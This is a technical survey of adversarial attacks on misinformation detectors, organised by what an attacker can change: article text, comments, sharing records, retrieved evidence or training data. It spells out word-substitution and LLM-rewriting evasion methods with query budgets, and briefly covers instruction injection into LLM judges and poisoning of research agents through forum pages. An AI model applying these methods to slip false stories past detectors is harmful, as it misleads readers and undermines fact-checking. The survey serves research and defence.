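# Attacker access models in adversarial attacks on misinformation detectors

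## What a misinformation detector reads and who can write to it

A misinformation detector is a program that estimates whether a news item is false. Shu, Sliva and colleagues pointed out in *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017), an early survey of the field, that human fact-checking takes expertise and time. A program can process far more posts than a newsroom can. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to what it reads, intended to make it give a wrong answer.

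The changes an attacker can make depend on who the attacker is. The writer of a false story can reword it before publication. Someone who wants to discredit a true story in a newspaper they don't own cannot change its text, but they can usually comment on it, share it from accounts they control, or publish something elsewhere that contradicts it. A detector may hold up well against one of these attackers and fail against the other, so the results of an attack experiment mean little unless readers know which attacker the experimenter had in mind. An access model specifies which of the detector's inputs an attacker can change, when, within what budget, and with what knowledge of the detector.

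Shu and colleagues define fake news as news that is intentionally and verifiably false. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term misinformation, which covers false or misleading information whatever the intent. A detector learns to predict the labels on its training examples and has no access to intent. GossipCop, a popular test collection, takes its labels from a fact-checking website of the same name. PHEME, another test collection, separates rumours from non-rumours around nine breaking news events, which is not quite the same as separating false from true.

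### Four inputs

One can write a detector as a function of everything it might read:

$$f(x, C, G, E) \to \{0, 1\}$$

Here $x$ is the article, with its title, text and source. $C$ is the list of comments on it, $G$ is the record of who shared it and when, and $E$ is the outside evidence the detector looks up. A typical detector computes a probability and compares it with a threshold to output 1 for "false" or 0 for "real". Many detectors use only one or two of the four inputs, and public datasets give developers little reason to use more. Wei and colleagues found that most current datasets still test only one or two signals at a time.

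Detectors that read $x$ alone mostly learn which features of style, such as vocabulary, sentence structure or clickbait headlines, go with false stories in the training set. A detector can also judge an article by its source alone. BS Detector, a browser extension that Shu and colleagues describe, searches a web page for links and checks them against a hand-made list of unreliable domains.

dEFEND is the standard example of a detector that reads comments. As Le, Wang and Lee explain in *MALCOM* (2020), it reads the article and comments together through a "co-attention" layer, which learns which parts of one matter for interpreting the other. All comment-reading detectors rely on the idea that readers react differently to false news, for instance with open disbelief. CSI, another detector of this type, ignores the article's text and reads the sequence of comments, plus features of the network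 of users who took part in the discussion.

Those network features belong to the third input. Shu and colleagues describe each act of spreading as a triple of a user, a post and a time, and a detector can treat these triples as a graph. Their survey also covers work by Tacchini and colleagues, who linked Facebook users to the posts they had liked and used the pattern of links to predict which posts were hoaxes. Such a detector relies on the observation that certain groups of users repeatedly engage with certain kinds of news, so it doesn't need to analyze language.

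Evidence is the fourth input. An older type of system checks whether a claim follows from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between entities. A newer type searches the web or a document collection, gives the passages it finds to a large language model (LLM), and asks it for a verdict. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

An LLM can also serve as the judge without retrieval. The operator gives it a claim and a prompt, and it returns a label, often with an explanation. This doesn't add a fifth input, but it changes what an attacker can achieve by writing to the existing ones. Wei and colleagues stress that in an LLM judge, the operator's instructions and the untrusted news text share one stretch of natural language. Anyone who can write to the text can try to slip in instructions as well as misleading content. An ordinary classifier has no instructions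 to override because it only maps text to a label. Some systems also let the model split a claim into parts, choose search tools and combine partial verdicts, so one bad intermediate result can spoil the final answer.

An attacker gains nothing by changing an input that $f$ ignores. For example, adding comments to a post has no effect on a detector that uses only the post's writing style. An analysis of any attack should therefore first establish whether the target detector uses the input that the attack changes.

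### The parts of an access model

Five questions pin an access model down:

1. Which of the inputs can the attacker change?
2. Can the attacker edit and delete what is there, or only add to it?
3. Does the attacker act before publication, after it, or while the detector is still in training?
4. How much can the attacker change, counted in words, comments, accounts or pages?
5. What does the attacker know about the detector?

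Tong, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CogniDir*, give a compact formal version for attackers who can only comment. The article $x$ stays fixed. The attacker adds a set of malicious comments to the original ones, and the detector then judges the pair $(x, C')$, where

$$C' = C \cup C^{adv}$$

An attacker who adds comments, unlike one who edits them, leaves everything from $C$ intact in $C'$, so the budget is relative to the number of existing comments. For example, one detector that Le and colleagues tested averages the vector representations of all the comments (the lists of numbers that stand for each text). One malicious comment gets 1/51 of the weight in that average under an article with 50 honest comments, and all of it under an article with none. Le and colleagues therefore measure the budget as an attack ratio, the number of injected comments divided by the number of existing ones,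 so adding four comments to ten gives a ratio of 40%. The ratio is undefined for an article without comments, where a single added comment has the most weight.

Timing also affects what an attacker can do with a given budget. Le and colleagues report their clean accuracy figures for detectors that read the first ten comments of each article. If a detector has such a cut-off, an attacker who posts the eleventh comment changes the web page but not the detector's input.

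Counting works less well for evidence, because the difficulty of planting a page depends on where it has to appear. One page on a site with an editorial desk may be harder to plant than a hundred on open forums. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) introduces the "content-injection barrier", which is the level of publisher authority an attacker must obtain and the editorial process they must pass before their text can appear on a given kind of site. The study applies this to search engines that write an answer and cite sources for it, sorting the cited pages by who publishes them to estimate how hard it would be to get into the citations.

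*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) studies a low-effort attack in which the attacker only publishes a plausible news report where a news archive will collect it. The attacker knows the question the system will answer but has no access to the model, its prompts or its weights. The study targets a system that forecasts quantities, so its results do not carry over directly to misinformation detectors, but an attacker would have the same access to a detector that reads evidence.

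The same action can also fall under different access models. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), the attacker comments on a Reddit thread or edits a Wikipedia article, and an LLM agent later retrieves the page as a source during web research. A comment is an entry in $C$ for a detector that reads the comments under a news item, but the same comment is part of $E$ for a system that retrieves forum threads. An attacker's access therefore depends on which inputs the detector reads as well as on what the platform permits.

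### Where the distinction came from

Early research on attacking misinformation detectors rarely discussed access because it nearly always assumed that the attacker controlled the publication. Le and colleagues objected to this assumption in 2020. They reviewed the few existing attacks, which distorted small facts in an article, hid its questionable content, or swapped its source for a reputable one, and found that most assumed the attacker had "full ownership" of the publication. An attacker who is not the publisher cannot change an article's title or text after publication. Le and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter setting, in which the attacker can only add comments, with no control over the source or content. They built a comment generator, MALCOM, to show that attacks in this setting work.

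How much the objection matters depends on what the attacker wants. A promotion attack makes false news pass as real, while a demotion attack gets real news flagged as false. The person with the most reason to promote a false story is often the person who wrote it, so full ownership is a fair assumption for that attacker. It is rarely fair for demotion, because hardly anyone who wants a true report flagged can edit it. Le and colleagues conjectured that attackers might be hired for either job, but the argument doesn't depend on this, since a rival or a partisan has enough motive without being paid.

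Later work has adopted the distinction. Tong and colleagues treat publisher-controlled text and open comment sections as separate attack surfaces that require different capabilities. Wei and colleagues divide attacks into those on content, social context and evidence, and note that only content attacks assume control over the item itself.

The table sets out the access models in this terminology.

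| Access model | What the attacker can do | What the attacker cannot do | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher access | Write and reword the title, text and source details before publication | Decide how others comment or share, or what a search returns | The article must still get the false claim across |
| Comment injection | Add comments to an article someone else controls | Edit the article; change or delete existing comments | The number of existing comments; moderation |
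| Sharing access | Make controlled accounts share posts, which adds links to the sharing record | Edit the article; remove other people's shares | The number of accounts and how credible their histories look |
| Evidence access | Place pages where a fact-checking system may retrieve them | Edit the item under judgment; dictate the search ranking or the verdict | How hard it is to publish on sites that the system retrieves |
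| Training-data access | Add or alter examples from which the detector learns | Change the item when the detector finally judges it | The attacker's share of the training data |

These rows describe kinds of access, and one person can hold several. A publisher, for example, can also open an account and comment. A single act can also fall under two rows. A comment under an article adds text to $C$ and, for a detector like CSI, also adds a participant to the user network. Le and colleagues removed the network part of CSI for their tests because neither of their datasets contained network information, so their CSI results cover only the text channel.

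### Knowledge is a separate matter

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge separately. Vassilev, an author of the taxonomy, classifies attacks as white box, grey box or black box by the attacker's knowledge in slides on the same subject. A white-box attacker knows the detector's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. A grey-box attacker knows only the detector's general design, and a black-box attacker knows neither.

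Terms such as "white-box" and "black-box" don't specify what the attacker can change. Suppose a research group releases a detector that reads comments, along with all its weights. A commenter who downloads it has white-box knowledge but can still only add comments. The owner of a false-news site controls every word of every article but has black-box knowledge, and may not know which detector a platform runs, or whether it runs one. The commenter knows more and the site owner can change more, so neither is simply the stronger attacker.

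Access can be treated as fixing the set of inputs an attacker can reach, and knowledge as determining how well the attacker can search that set. If no reachable input changes the label, even perfect knowledge does not help. A defence that withstands every reachable input is therefore safe against less knowledgeable attackers with the same access, but this guarantee no longer holds once the access widens. Experiments rarely establish such a guarantee. They usually show that one search failed, and a better search over the same set might succeed.

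An attacker without the target's weights can still use white-box methods by training their own detector, called a surrogate, and crafting the attack against it. If the attack also works on the real target, it transfers. Le and colleagues assumed that the attacker cannot even send test queries to the target, which is stricter than much earlier work on black-box attacks. But they also let the surrogate and the target learn from the same training data, which gives the attacker a lot of knowledge for a black-box setting. They justify this by arguing that reliable labels for false news are scarce and mostly public, so any two detectors will probably share many of them. That is plausible for academic detectors, but less so for a platform with years of private fact-checking records.

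The deep-research study uses "black-box" in yet another sense. Its attacker cannot see the agent itself but can query the same search engine, and so learn which forum pages tend to come up for a topic. The label alone gives little information about access, so readers need to check what the attacker can query and which data they hold. Wei and colleagues complain that many published attacks assume white-box access, large query budgets or repeated feedback from the target, and they ask for tests with less of each.

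### What a success rate counts

The usual score for an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacked items that receive the wrong or the targeted label. This rate can overstate an attack's effect because it includes items that already had that label before the attack.

Take 100 false articles and a promotion attack after which the detector labels 90 of them real. Suppose that before the attack the detector had caught 70 and let 30 through. The attack then turned 60 of the 70 articles that were left to turn, or 86%. Now suppose that the detector was poor and had caught only 12. In that case 88 articles were passing as real anyway, and the attack turned 2 out of 12, or 17%. Both experiments can report that 90% of false articles passed as real. If $b$ is the share with the targeted label before the attack and $a$ the share after it, and if the attack never spoils an item that was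 already passing, the share it actually turned is

$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

According to Le and colleagues, a success rate of 80% for an attack that targets the label "real" means that the attacker gets that label 80% of the time on articles that the detector should otherwise have predicted correctly. But their results include a row marked "baseline", with values from 0.42 to 0.65 depending on detector and dataset, which most likely gives the rate with no malicious comment. If so, the rate cannot cover only false articles that the detector had caught, because the baseline would then be zero. A value near one half is about what one would expect if real and false articles were counted together, with the real ones counting as successes from the start. The five target detectors were also mediocre before any attack, with accuracies between 0.61 and 0.78. The effect of the attack is therefore the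 difference between the paper's success rates of around 90% and a baseline of roughly half.

Tong and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an attack as successful only if the detector was right before it and wrong after it. They include flips in both directions. This measure is cleaner, but combining the directions hides whether a detector is easier to push towards "real" or "false", and those two errors do different kinds of harm.

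Other measures also need careful interpretation. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (2025), a study of detectors that use the sharing record, reports success rates and an average reduction of 71.90% in the predicted probability that false posts are fake. A lower probability changes the outcome only if it falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a post that drops from 0.95 to 0.55 is still flagged. For evidence attacks, Wei and colleagues recommend reporting retrieval and verdict results separately, since a system may retrieve a planted page and still reach the right verdict.

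### What platforms disclose

The published attacks discussed here were tested against academic detectors on public datasets. Whether they would work on a platform depends on what the platform's system reads. Meta has published a partial account of its system's inputs.

Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) describes a classifier that estimated how likely a third-party fact-checker was to call a post false. Its signals included whether the Page sharing the post had spread false news before, whether comments contained phrases of disbelief, and whether users had reported the post. The weight of each signal varied by country, and Facebook used the prediction to help decide which posts to send to fact-checkers. Reports could not trigger a fact-check on their own, since people also report things they merely dislike. "There are no clean signals about false news," as product manager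 Antonia Woodford put it. Facebook was therefore already dealing with input much like what a classifier would receive in a demotion attack made through comments and reports.

A similar system was still in use in 2025, at least outside the United States. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated that April, lists user flags and comments that express disbelief among the signals for detecting likely misinformation in many countries. A separate Meta page on its approach to misinformation adds how fast the content is spreading. These signals cover two of the four inputs, comments and part of the sharing record, and add user reports, which any account can submit.

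Meta is shrinking the fact-checking programme around this system. It ended the programme in the United States in 2025 and turned to Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday* quoted the company's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, as promising no new fact-checks and no fact-checkers in the country. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checking, and that its Oversight Board was urging it to keep both.

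Le and colleagues assume that a platform removes whatever its detector flags, but Meta says that a post its system predicts to be misinformation may appear lower in people's feeds until a fact-checker has reviewed it. Under Meta's system, a successful demotion attack would somewhat reduce a true story's reach during its first hours or days. A successful promotion attack would keep a false story out of the fact-checkers' queue, unless they found it on their own.

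Neither the 2018 description nor the 2025 page gives the type of model, its thresholds, its error rates or any results from testing it against deliberate manipulation. It is also unclear from Meta's 2025 page whether any such prediction still runs on American posts. An outsider can name several of the signals and write to some of them, but there is no published figure for how many disbelieving comments it would take to push a true story down the feed.

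## Publishers who change the wording or facts of their own articles

A publisher can redraft an article as often as they like before it appears. If they can run a detector or submit drafts to one, they can test each draft and keep one that passes. They can still edit the article after publication, but this helps less because the platform may already have scored the post and readers may have copied the earlier version.

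The main limit on the publisher is the message. Someone who wants readers to believe that a safe vaccine kills people gains nothing from a version that passes the detector because it no longer makes that claim. The text also has to be readable and believable. In symbols, the publisher looks for a new version $x'$ of the article $x$ such that

$$f(x') = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad m(x') = m(x)$$

where 0 is the label "real" and $m$ stands for the message. Nobody has a formula for $m$. Experimenters use similarity scores or human judgement in its place, and much of the doubt about how well these attacks work comes from that substitution.

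The owner of a false-news site can copy a newspaper's report, change a fact and publish the altered version, even though they cannot edit the original. Some of the earliest experiments on misinformation detectors simulated this attack.

### Changing the facts and keeping the style

In *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) tested Fakebox, a detector that scores an article's title, content and web domain separately. The content score measures how closely the writing resembles real news, without checking any facts. On a scale of 0 to 1, Fakebox labels an article "impartial" above 0.6, "biased" below 0.4 and "unsure" in between.

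Zhou and colleagues took real articles that Fakebox had labelled impartial and altered them by hand in three ways:

- **Fact distortion** changes a detail such as a person, place, time or number. In an article about Walmart, they replaced the company's name with "Apple" throughout. The score fell by 0.0073.
- **Subject-object exchange** reverses who did what to whom, so that a report of police shooting a gangster becomes a report of a gangster shooting a policeman. The score did not change at all.
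- **Cause confounding** invents a causal link between unrelated events, or cuts parts of a story so that the rest misleads. They mixed the text of an article about Walmart, which scored 0.7151, with one about local politics in Cleveland, which scored 0.7652. The mixture scored 0.8585, higher than either.

These are individual examples. Zhou and colleagues say that tampering with other articles also changed the score little, but they give no success rate. The cause-confounding test is weaker than its name suggests. It only mixes two articles, which shows that Fakebox tolerates incoherent text but not that it would accept a carefully argued false cause.

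Fakebox was also a poor detector before anyone attacked it. Its reported accuracy was above 95%, but on 6,335 articles from a public dataset it classified about 52.77% correctly and 31.79% incorrectly, and gave no definite verdict on the rest. It labelled as biased 56% of the 2,636 real articles on which it gave a definite verdict. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the real articles it got wrong often contained amateurish writing and words such as "terror", "prison" and "Trump". Fakebox could therefore rate an amateur reporter's true story as less reliable than a forgery based on a professional article.

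The failure on changed facts would remain even in a much better detector of the same kind. Suppose a detector reduces an article to features of its form, $\varphi(x)$, and applies some rule $g$ to them:

$$f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$$

If an edit leaves $\varphi(x)$ unchanged, the output stays the same whatever $g$ is. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result of the subject-object exchange to the unchanged word frequencies. Suppose a test set consists of pairs, each with a true article and a copy that has one wrong fact but identical features. The detector must give both articles in a pair the same label, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%. More training cannot raise that score because the features don't contain the information that distinguishes the two articles.

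Newer language models take word order into account, so swapping the gangster and the policeman would change their features. But the text of a well-written report doesn't show whether a shooting injured 12 people or killed 24. A model may have learned well-known facts from its training data, but that data usually predates today's news.

Zhou and colleagues therefore argued for checking facts as well as style. They proposed a knowledge graph that the public would maintain. People who knew about an event would enter who did what, to whom, when and where, and a detector would compare these entries with facts extracted from the article. Local people and bystanders often learn of an event before professional fact-checkers do, which matters because false news tends to spread early. Zhou and colleagues call this a "straw man solution", and they did not build it. They say its main weakness is that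 attackers could edit the graph too. The proposal would stop a publisher who can change the article but not the graph, provided that someone had already entered the right fact.

### Controlling what the classifier sees over time

In *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, Horne, Nørregaard and Adalı (2019) considered a publisher who puts out a stream of articles. They studied three attacks: hiding questionable content, borrowing features of real news, and blocking the collection of training data. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023) describes their work as a test of text-based classifiers over time and against attacks that manipulate news sources.

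A publisher can hide questionable content so that material that would expose the publisher stays out of the classifier's input, but a publisher who hides too much no longer spreads the false claim. A publisher can also borrow features, which keeps the claim but changes the cues around it, and can extend this to imitating a whole outlet.

Without changing any article, a publisher can try to keep a detector from retraining on the site's recent news by blocking automated visitors. If this works, the detector has to judge the site's new articles by patterns it learned from old ones. The publisher only needs to be able to withhold their own articles, not to add or alter training examples. A detector's operator could get around a block by collecting copies from social media, so the attack probably works best for small sites whose articles few people repost.

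### Changing the words and keeping the claim

Most later work studies a different kind of edit, which leaves the claim alone and tries to change the verdict. Write $y(x)$ for the correct label of an article. The two kinds of edit are then mirror images:

$$\text{changed fact:} \quad y(x') \neq y(x), \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

$$\text{reworded claim:} \quad y(x') = y(x), \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

A publisher can evade a detector by rewording a claim if the detector is too sensitive to small edits, or by changing a fact if it is not sensitive enough. Training the detector to ignore small edits should help against rewording, but it may also make it miss a changed date or name.

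Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* that software could do the rewording. They used TextAttack, a library of attack methods, to reword false articles that detectors had caught so that the detectors accepted them.

A typical word-substitution attack has five steps:

1. **Rank the words.** The attacker hides each word in turn and records how much the detector's score changes. If $s(x)$ is the score for "false" and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of that word is $s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$.
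2. **Propose replacements.** For the most important words, the attacker collects alternatives from a thesaurus or a language model. BERT-ATTACK, one of the strongest methods, uses BERT, a small language model that predicts hidden words from their context.
3. **Check the meaning.** The attacker discards replacements that fit badly. TextFooler, a similar method, requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one.
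4. **Query the detector.** The attacker submits the altered text and keeps the changes that lower the score most.
5. **Stop** when the label flips, or when the replacements or the permitted queries run out.

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives an example from a test on propaganda. A sentence began by dismissing "the hysteria of the left" and went on to praise the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. A small neural network classified it as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. After trying 26 versions, BERT-ATTACK changed the first word from "Despite" to "Given", and the network then classified the sentence as not propaganda, with 54.65% certainty.

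Their benchmark, BODEGA, compares eight attacks on four tasks. Detectors have to recognise news articles from hyperpartisan outlets, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that begin with a rumour. The attacker sees the detector's numerical score as well as its label, and knows its general design and training data. This is grey-box knowledge, and a generous version of it. BODEGA gives each attacked text a score:

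$$\text{BODEGA} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

The confusion score is 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise. A separate language model estimates how much of the meaning is preserved, and character similarity measures how much of the spelling is preserved. The benchmark counts queries but does not limit them.

SCPN, a method that paraphrases whole texts, shows why attacks should be judged on how well they preserve meaning as well as on success rate and number of queries. It changed the decision on 82% of hyperpartisan articles with only about 12 queries each, but its semantic similarity was 0.09, meaning that the paraphrases had lost most of the articles' meaning.

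BERT-ATTACK did much better. Averaged over four detectors, it changed the decision on 90% of the articles with a semantic similarity of 0.63, using 910 queries per article. It changed the decision on 72% of propaganda sentences, with about 76 queries each. Larger detectors were not reliably safer. On the fact-checking task, the best promotion attack scored 27% higher against Gemma, a seven-billion-parameter model, than against the much smaller BERT, although Gemma was more accurate on unaltered text. On hyperpartisan news, Gemma was the harder target.

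Only BODEGA's hyperpartisan and propaganda tasks cleanly match a publisher's access. BODEGA lets the attacker change everything in the input, including other users' replies in the rumour task and the evidence in the fact-checking task. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by noting that anyone can reply to a tweet or edit Wikipedia, but being able to add a reply doesn't let an attacker rewrite someone else's.

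The 90% and 72% figures also include changes of decision that correct the detector's mistakes. BODEGA's stricter test uses only non-credible texts that the detector had caught. In that test, the best attacks on each task scored between 0.39 and 0.57 against BERT, so promotion works too, though not on every text.

### When a small edit makes a new claim

Przybyła and colleagues also read 80 successful attacks themselves, taking the 20 with the highest BODEGA scores in each task. All 80 were by BERT-ATTACK against the small neural network. In 82.5% of them, the text kept its meaning well enough for the original label to apply. The share among all successful attacks is probably lower, since the sample contained only the highest-scoring ones.

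The attacks substantially changed the meaning of five of the fact-checking examples and eight of the rumour threads, but none of the 20 propaganda sentences. One fact-checking claim correctly dated the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* to 1986. The attack changed the year to 1987, which changed the detector's verdict. The automatic score counted this as a success for the attacker, but the new claim was false and the detector had correctly rejected it, so Przybyła and colleagues classed the edit as a failed attack.

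Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on what the label describes. In a long article about the Syrian army retaking Aleppo, BERT-ATTACK changed "east" to "south" in one sentence. The edit introduced a factual error, but the label is still correct because the dataset labels articles by the political bias of their outlet. A fact-checker would have to treat the altered sentence as a new claim.

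Automatic similarity scores handle such cases badly because they treat a changed year as a tiny edit. The same problem appeared in InCrediblAE, a public competition run by the CheckThat! evaluation campaign in 2024, in which teams attacked detectors using an extended version of BODEGA. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) reports that the best entries replaced words one by one with suggestions from a language model. Human judges found that these attacks often changed the meaning of the whole phrase, and the automatic measures agreed poorly with their judgments. Some entries needed several thousand queries per text.

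### Attacks with few queries

A platform would probably notice someone submitting thousands of versions of the same article. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion therefore limited the attacker to 50 queries per text. They cite estimates that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day, although the sites don't publish their limits.

Their own attack, TREPAT, asks a large language model to rephrase short fragments of the text. The simple version submits these rephrasings directly. The full version breaks each rephrasing into small changes and tries combinations of them, keeping the five most promising at each stage. The full version needs more queries but usually stays closer to the original text.

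The table compares results with and without the limit. The results without it are averages over four detectors, while those with it are for BERT alone, so small differences between them are weak evidence of the limit's effect.

| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK, no limit: decisions changed | Queries used | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT simple, 50 queries | TREPAT full, 50 queries |
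|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 | 72% | 76 | 35% | 56% | 39% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 83% | 153 | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumour threads | 320 | 62% | 860 | 5% | 17% | 14% |
| Hyperpartisan articles | 709 | 90% | 910 | 0% | 30% | 19% |

BERT-ATTACK fell from 90% to zero on full articles because it ranks the words before replacing any. Ranking 709 words one at a time would take about 709 queries, so the attacker reaches the query limit before making a replacement. When Przybyła, McGill and Saggion skipped the ranking and chose words at random, the attack changed 11% of decisions. TREPAT, which also avoids the ranking, changed 30%.

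Two linguists compared TREPAT's output with that of the best competing method for each detector and task. Where they had a preference, they judged TREPAT better at preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This comparison was relative, so TREPAT's texts may not always have kept their original meaning. The linguists also found TREPAT's fact-checking examples less natural than the competitor's.

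XARELLO, an earlier attack from the same research group, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find out which changes tend to work. The attacker first practises on the target with many texts, and later attacks then need far fewer queries. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion point out that the practice may be wasted if the platform updates its detector frequently. A limit on attempts per article would miss this attacker, who spreads the attempts over many articles.

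TREPAT still relies on the detector's numerical score, which the attacker can use to check whether an unsuccessful change has brought the detector closer to changing its decision. A platform would normally reveal only the decision, or nothing at all. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, removed the score and cut the number of queries allowed to 10. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the first model's instructions based on which attempts failed. Automatic checks reject rewrites that drift from the original meaning or read badly.

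They tested 500 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, most of them one or two sentences long, against four systems that look up evidence. The last column of the table shows the results with a defence that simplifies each claim before the system processes it.

| System | How it works | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success | Success after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
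| Perplexity Sonar | Commercial model with live web search | 86.2% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| Verifact | Two language-model agents with Google search | 82.4% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ICL | Language model with examples in its prompt and Google search | 71.2% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| ClaimBuster | Older system that matches words | 61.0% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

The success rates appear to count only claims that each system judged correctly before the attack. For example, 19.95% matches 86 of Perplexity's 431 correct verdicts, while no whole number out of 500 gives that percentage. If so, the systems' earlier mistakes do not inflate the figures.

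ClaimBuster's 97% includes many reworded claims for which it returned "too little information", a result that Bethany and colleagues counted as an error. Whether such a result helps a publisher depends on what the platform does with undecided claims.

About 85% of the dataset's claims are false, so a system that called everything false would be about as accurate as Perplexity and immune to promotion attacks. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect either good judgement or a bias towards answering "false".

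Bethany and colleagues also ran four older word- and character-level attacks, which never exceeded 3.90% against the three newer systems. These attacks require a numerical score, so they targeted a surrogate model and relied on transfer. They too had only 10 queries, which is needlessly harsh because an attacker can query their own surrogate as often as they like. The low figures show that the attacks did badly under this limit, but not that transfer from a surrogate can't work.

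The rewriting attack may also change a claim's meaning. Successful rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals, and often used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", which can weaken a claim. "The senator reportedly took a bribe" may be true when "the senator took a bribe" is false, because a report of the bribe may exist. Bethany and colleagues checked for changed meaning with a language model and two similarity measures, and set the thresholds using human judgements on 200 pairs of claims, but they did not have people evaluate the successful attacks. Some of the 20% to 40% may therefore be new claims on which the system's new verdict was reasonable.

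### Which defences help

Query limits work well against attacks that test one word at a time, especially on long articles. They work less well against attacks that use language models, which can produce a plausible rewrite without finding out which words matter. In the 2026 experiment, the attack achieved 60% to 75% of its eventual successes within four attempts, so halving the limit from 10 to five would not have stopped most of them. The whole attack cost at most 50 cents per claim. Publishers can also easily get around a per-account limit by waiting another day or opening another account. However, none of these experiments combined a full-length article with feedback limited to the label, which is closer to what the owner of a false-news site would face, so the results for short claims may overstate the danger.

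Hiding the score helps for the same reason. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips will often end near the threshold, as the propaganda sentence did at 54.65%. Fakebox's rule would put such a score in the "unsure" band, and a platform could send texts in a similar band to human reviewers. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion recommend combining human and machine judgement, partly because people can easily spot many of the altered texts. An adaptive attacker would keep editing until the score left the band, but this would take more queries and probably damage the text more.

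They also recommend adversarial training, though they did not test it. The operator would run attacks on the detector, give the altered texts their correct labels and train on them. This should help against the kinds of edit in the training set. Labelling usually relies on the assumption that a small edit preserves the original label, but that assumption did not hold for five of the 20 best fact-checking attacks in the BODEGA sample. Training on the 1987 claim as if it were still true would teach the detector to accept a false date. Even correct labels don't solve the problem for a detector that relies only on form, because a true article and its altered copy may have the same features and opposite labels.

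Simplifying the text before judging it cut the success rate of the 2026 attack by 40% to 65%, depending on the system. The defence removes much of the hedging and complicated syntax that the attack adds. Bethany and colleagues don't report testing an attacker who knew about the simplifier and wrote claims to survive it. Simplifying can also introduce errors. TREPAT can generate attacks using requests to simplify a text, and these worked about as well as its basic request to rephrase. A simplifier that makes a hedged claim easier to judge may therefore cause errors on other claims.

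Checking a claim against knowledge is the only one of these defences that addresses changed facts. It is still vulnerable to rewording, because the system has to find the right evidence and compare it with the claim. ClaimBuster matched words and usually failed to find evidence for a reworded claim. Perplexity, which used live search, was the most resistant, but four systems are too few to show that search was the reason. Verifact also searched the web and was more accurate than ICL, but the attack succeeded against it more often. Wei and colleagues describe other attacks that paraphrase a claim to steer which evidence the system retrieves. A publisher who cannot place pages in the search results can therefore still influence what evidence a fact-checking system retrieves, because the system builds its search from the publisher's words.

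## Publishers who imitate the style or identity of a trusted outlet

A publisher who has never seen the detector can still guess that it is more likely to flag text that reads like a tabloid. The publisher can then use a language model to rewrite a whole article in the style of a respected newspaper while keeping its claims. This style attack changes nearly every sentence and needs no queries to the detector, whereas the word-substitution attacks described above change a few words at a time and need the detector's feedback to choose them. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, put the cost of a style attack at cents per article.

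The publisher can also copy the newspaper's name and website. This changes a different part of the detector's input, the source, and the detector may resist one kind of imitation but not the other.

### Why detectors learn style

Training rewards a detector for correct labels, regardless of which features it uses to produce them. If most real training articles come from professional newsrooms and most false ones from sensationalist sites, the detector can score well by recognising newsroom prose. Style is also easier to learn than truth because it can be identified from the text alone.

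*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detectors depend on such shortcuts. The study sorted existing datasets so that, for example, false items were mostly negative in tone in the training set and mostly positive in the test set. On PHEME, this cut the accuracy of a detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model, from 89.7% to 31.0%, though the percentages are consistent with a test set of only a few dozen posts. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell only from 90% to 85% on PolitiFact, and it rose on GossipCop.

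They then had a language model write the shortcut into the articles, again reversing its link to the labels between training and testing. With tone as the shortcut, DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. This is a worst case, because a publisher could not normally make the training data so lopsided, but it shows how completely a detector will rely on tone when tone predicts the label. Accuracy hardly changed for two larger language models that judged the articles without training on them, but they had started at only 53.9% and 58.8%.

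### False news in the style of CNN

In the best-known test of a style attack, *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rewrite false articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The articles came from three collections: PolitiFact (450 articles), GossipCop (7,916) and Labeled Unreliable News, or LUN (7,500), whose unreliable articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. They tested 13 detectors on a fifth of each collection (only 90 articles for PolitiFact) and kept the rest for training.

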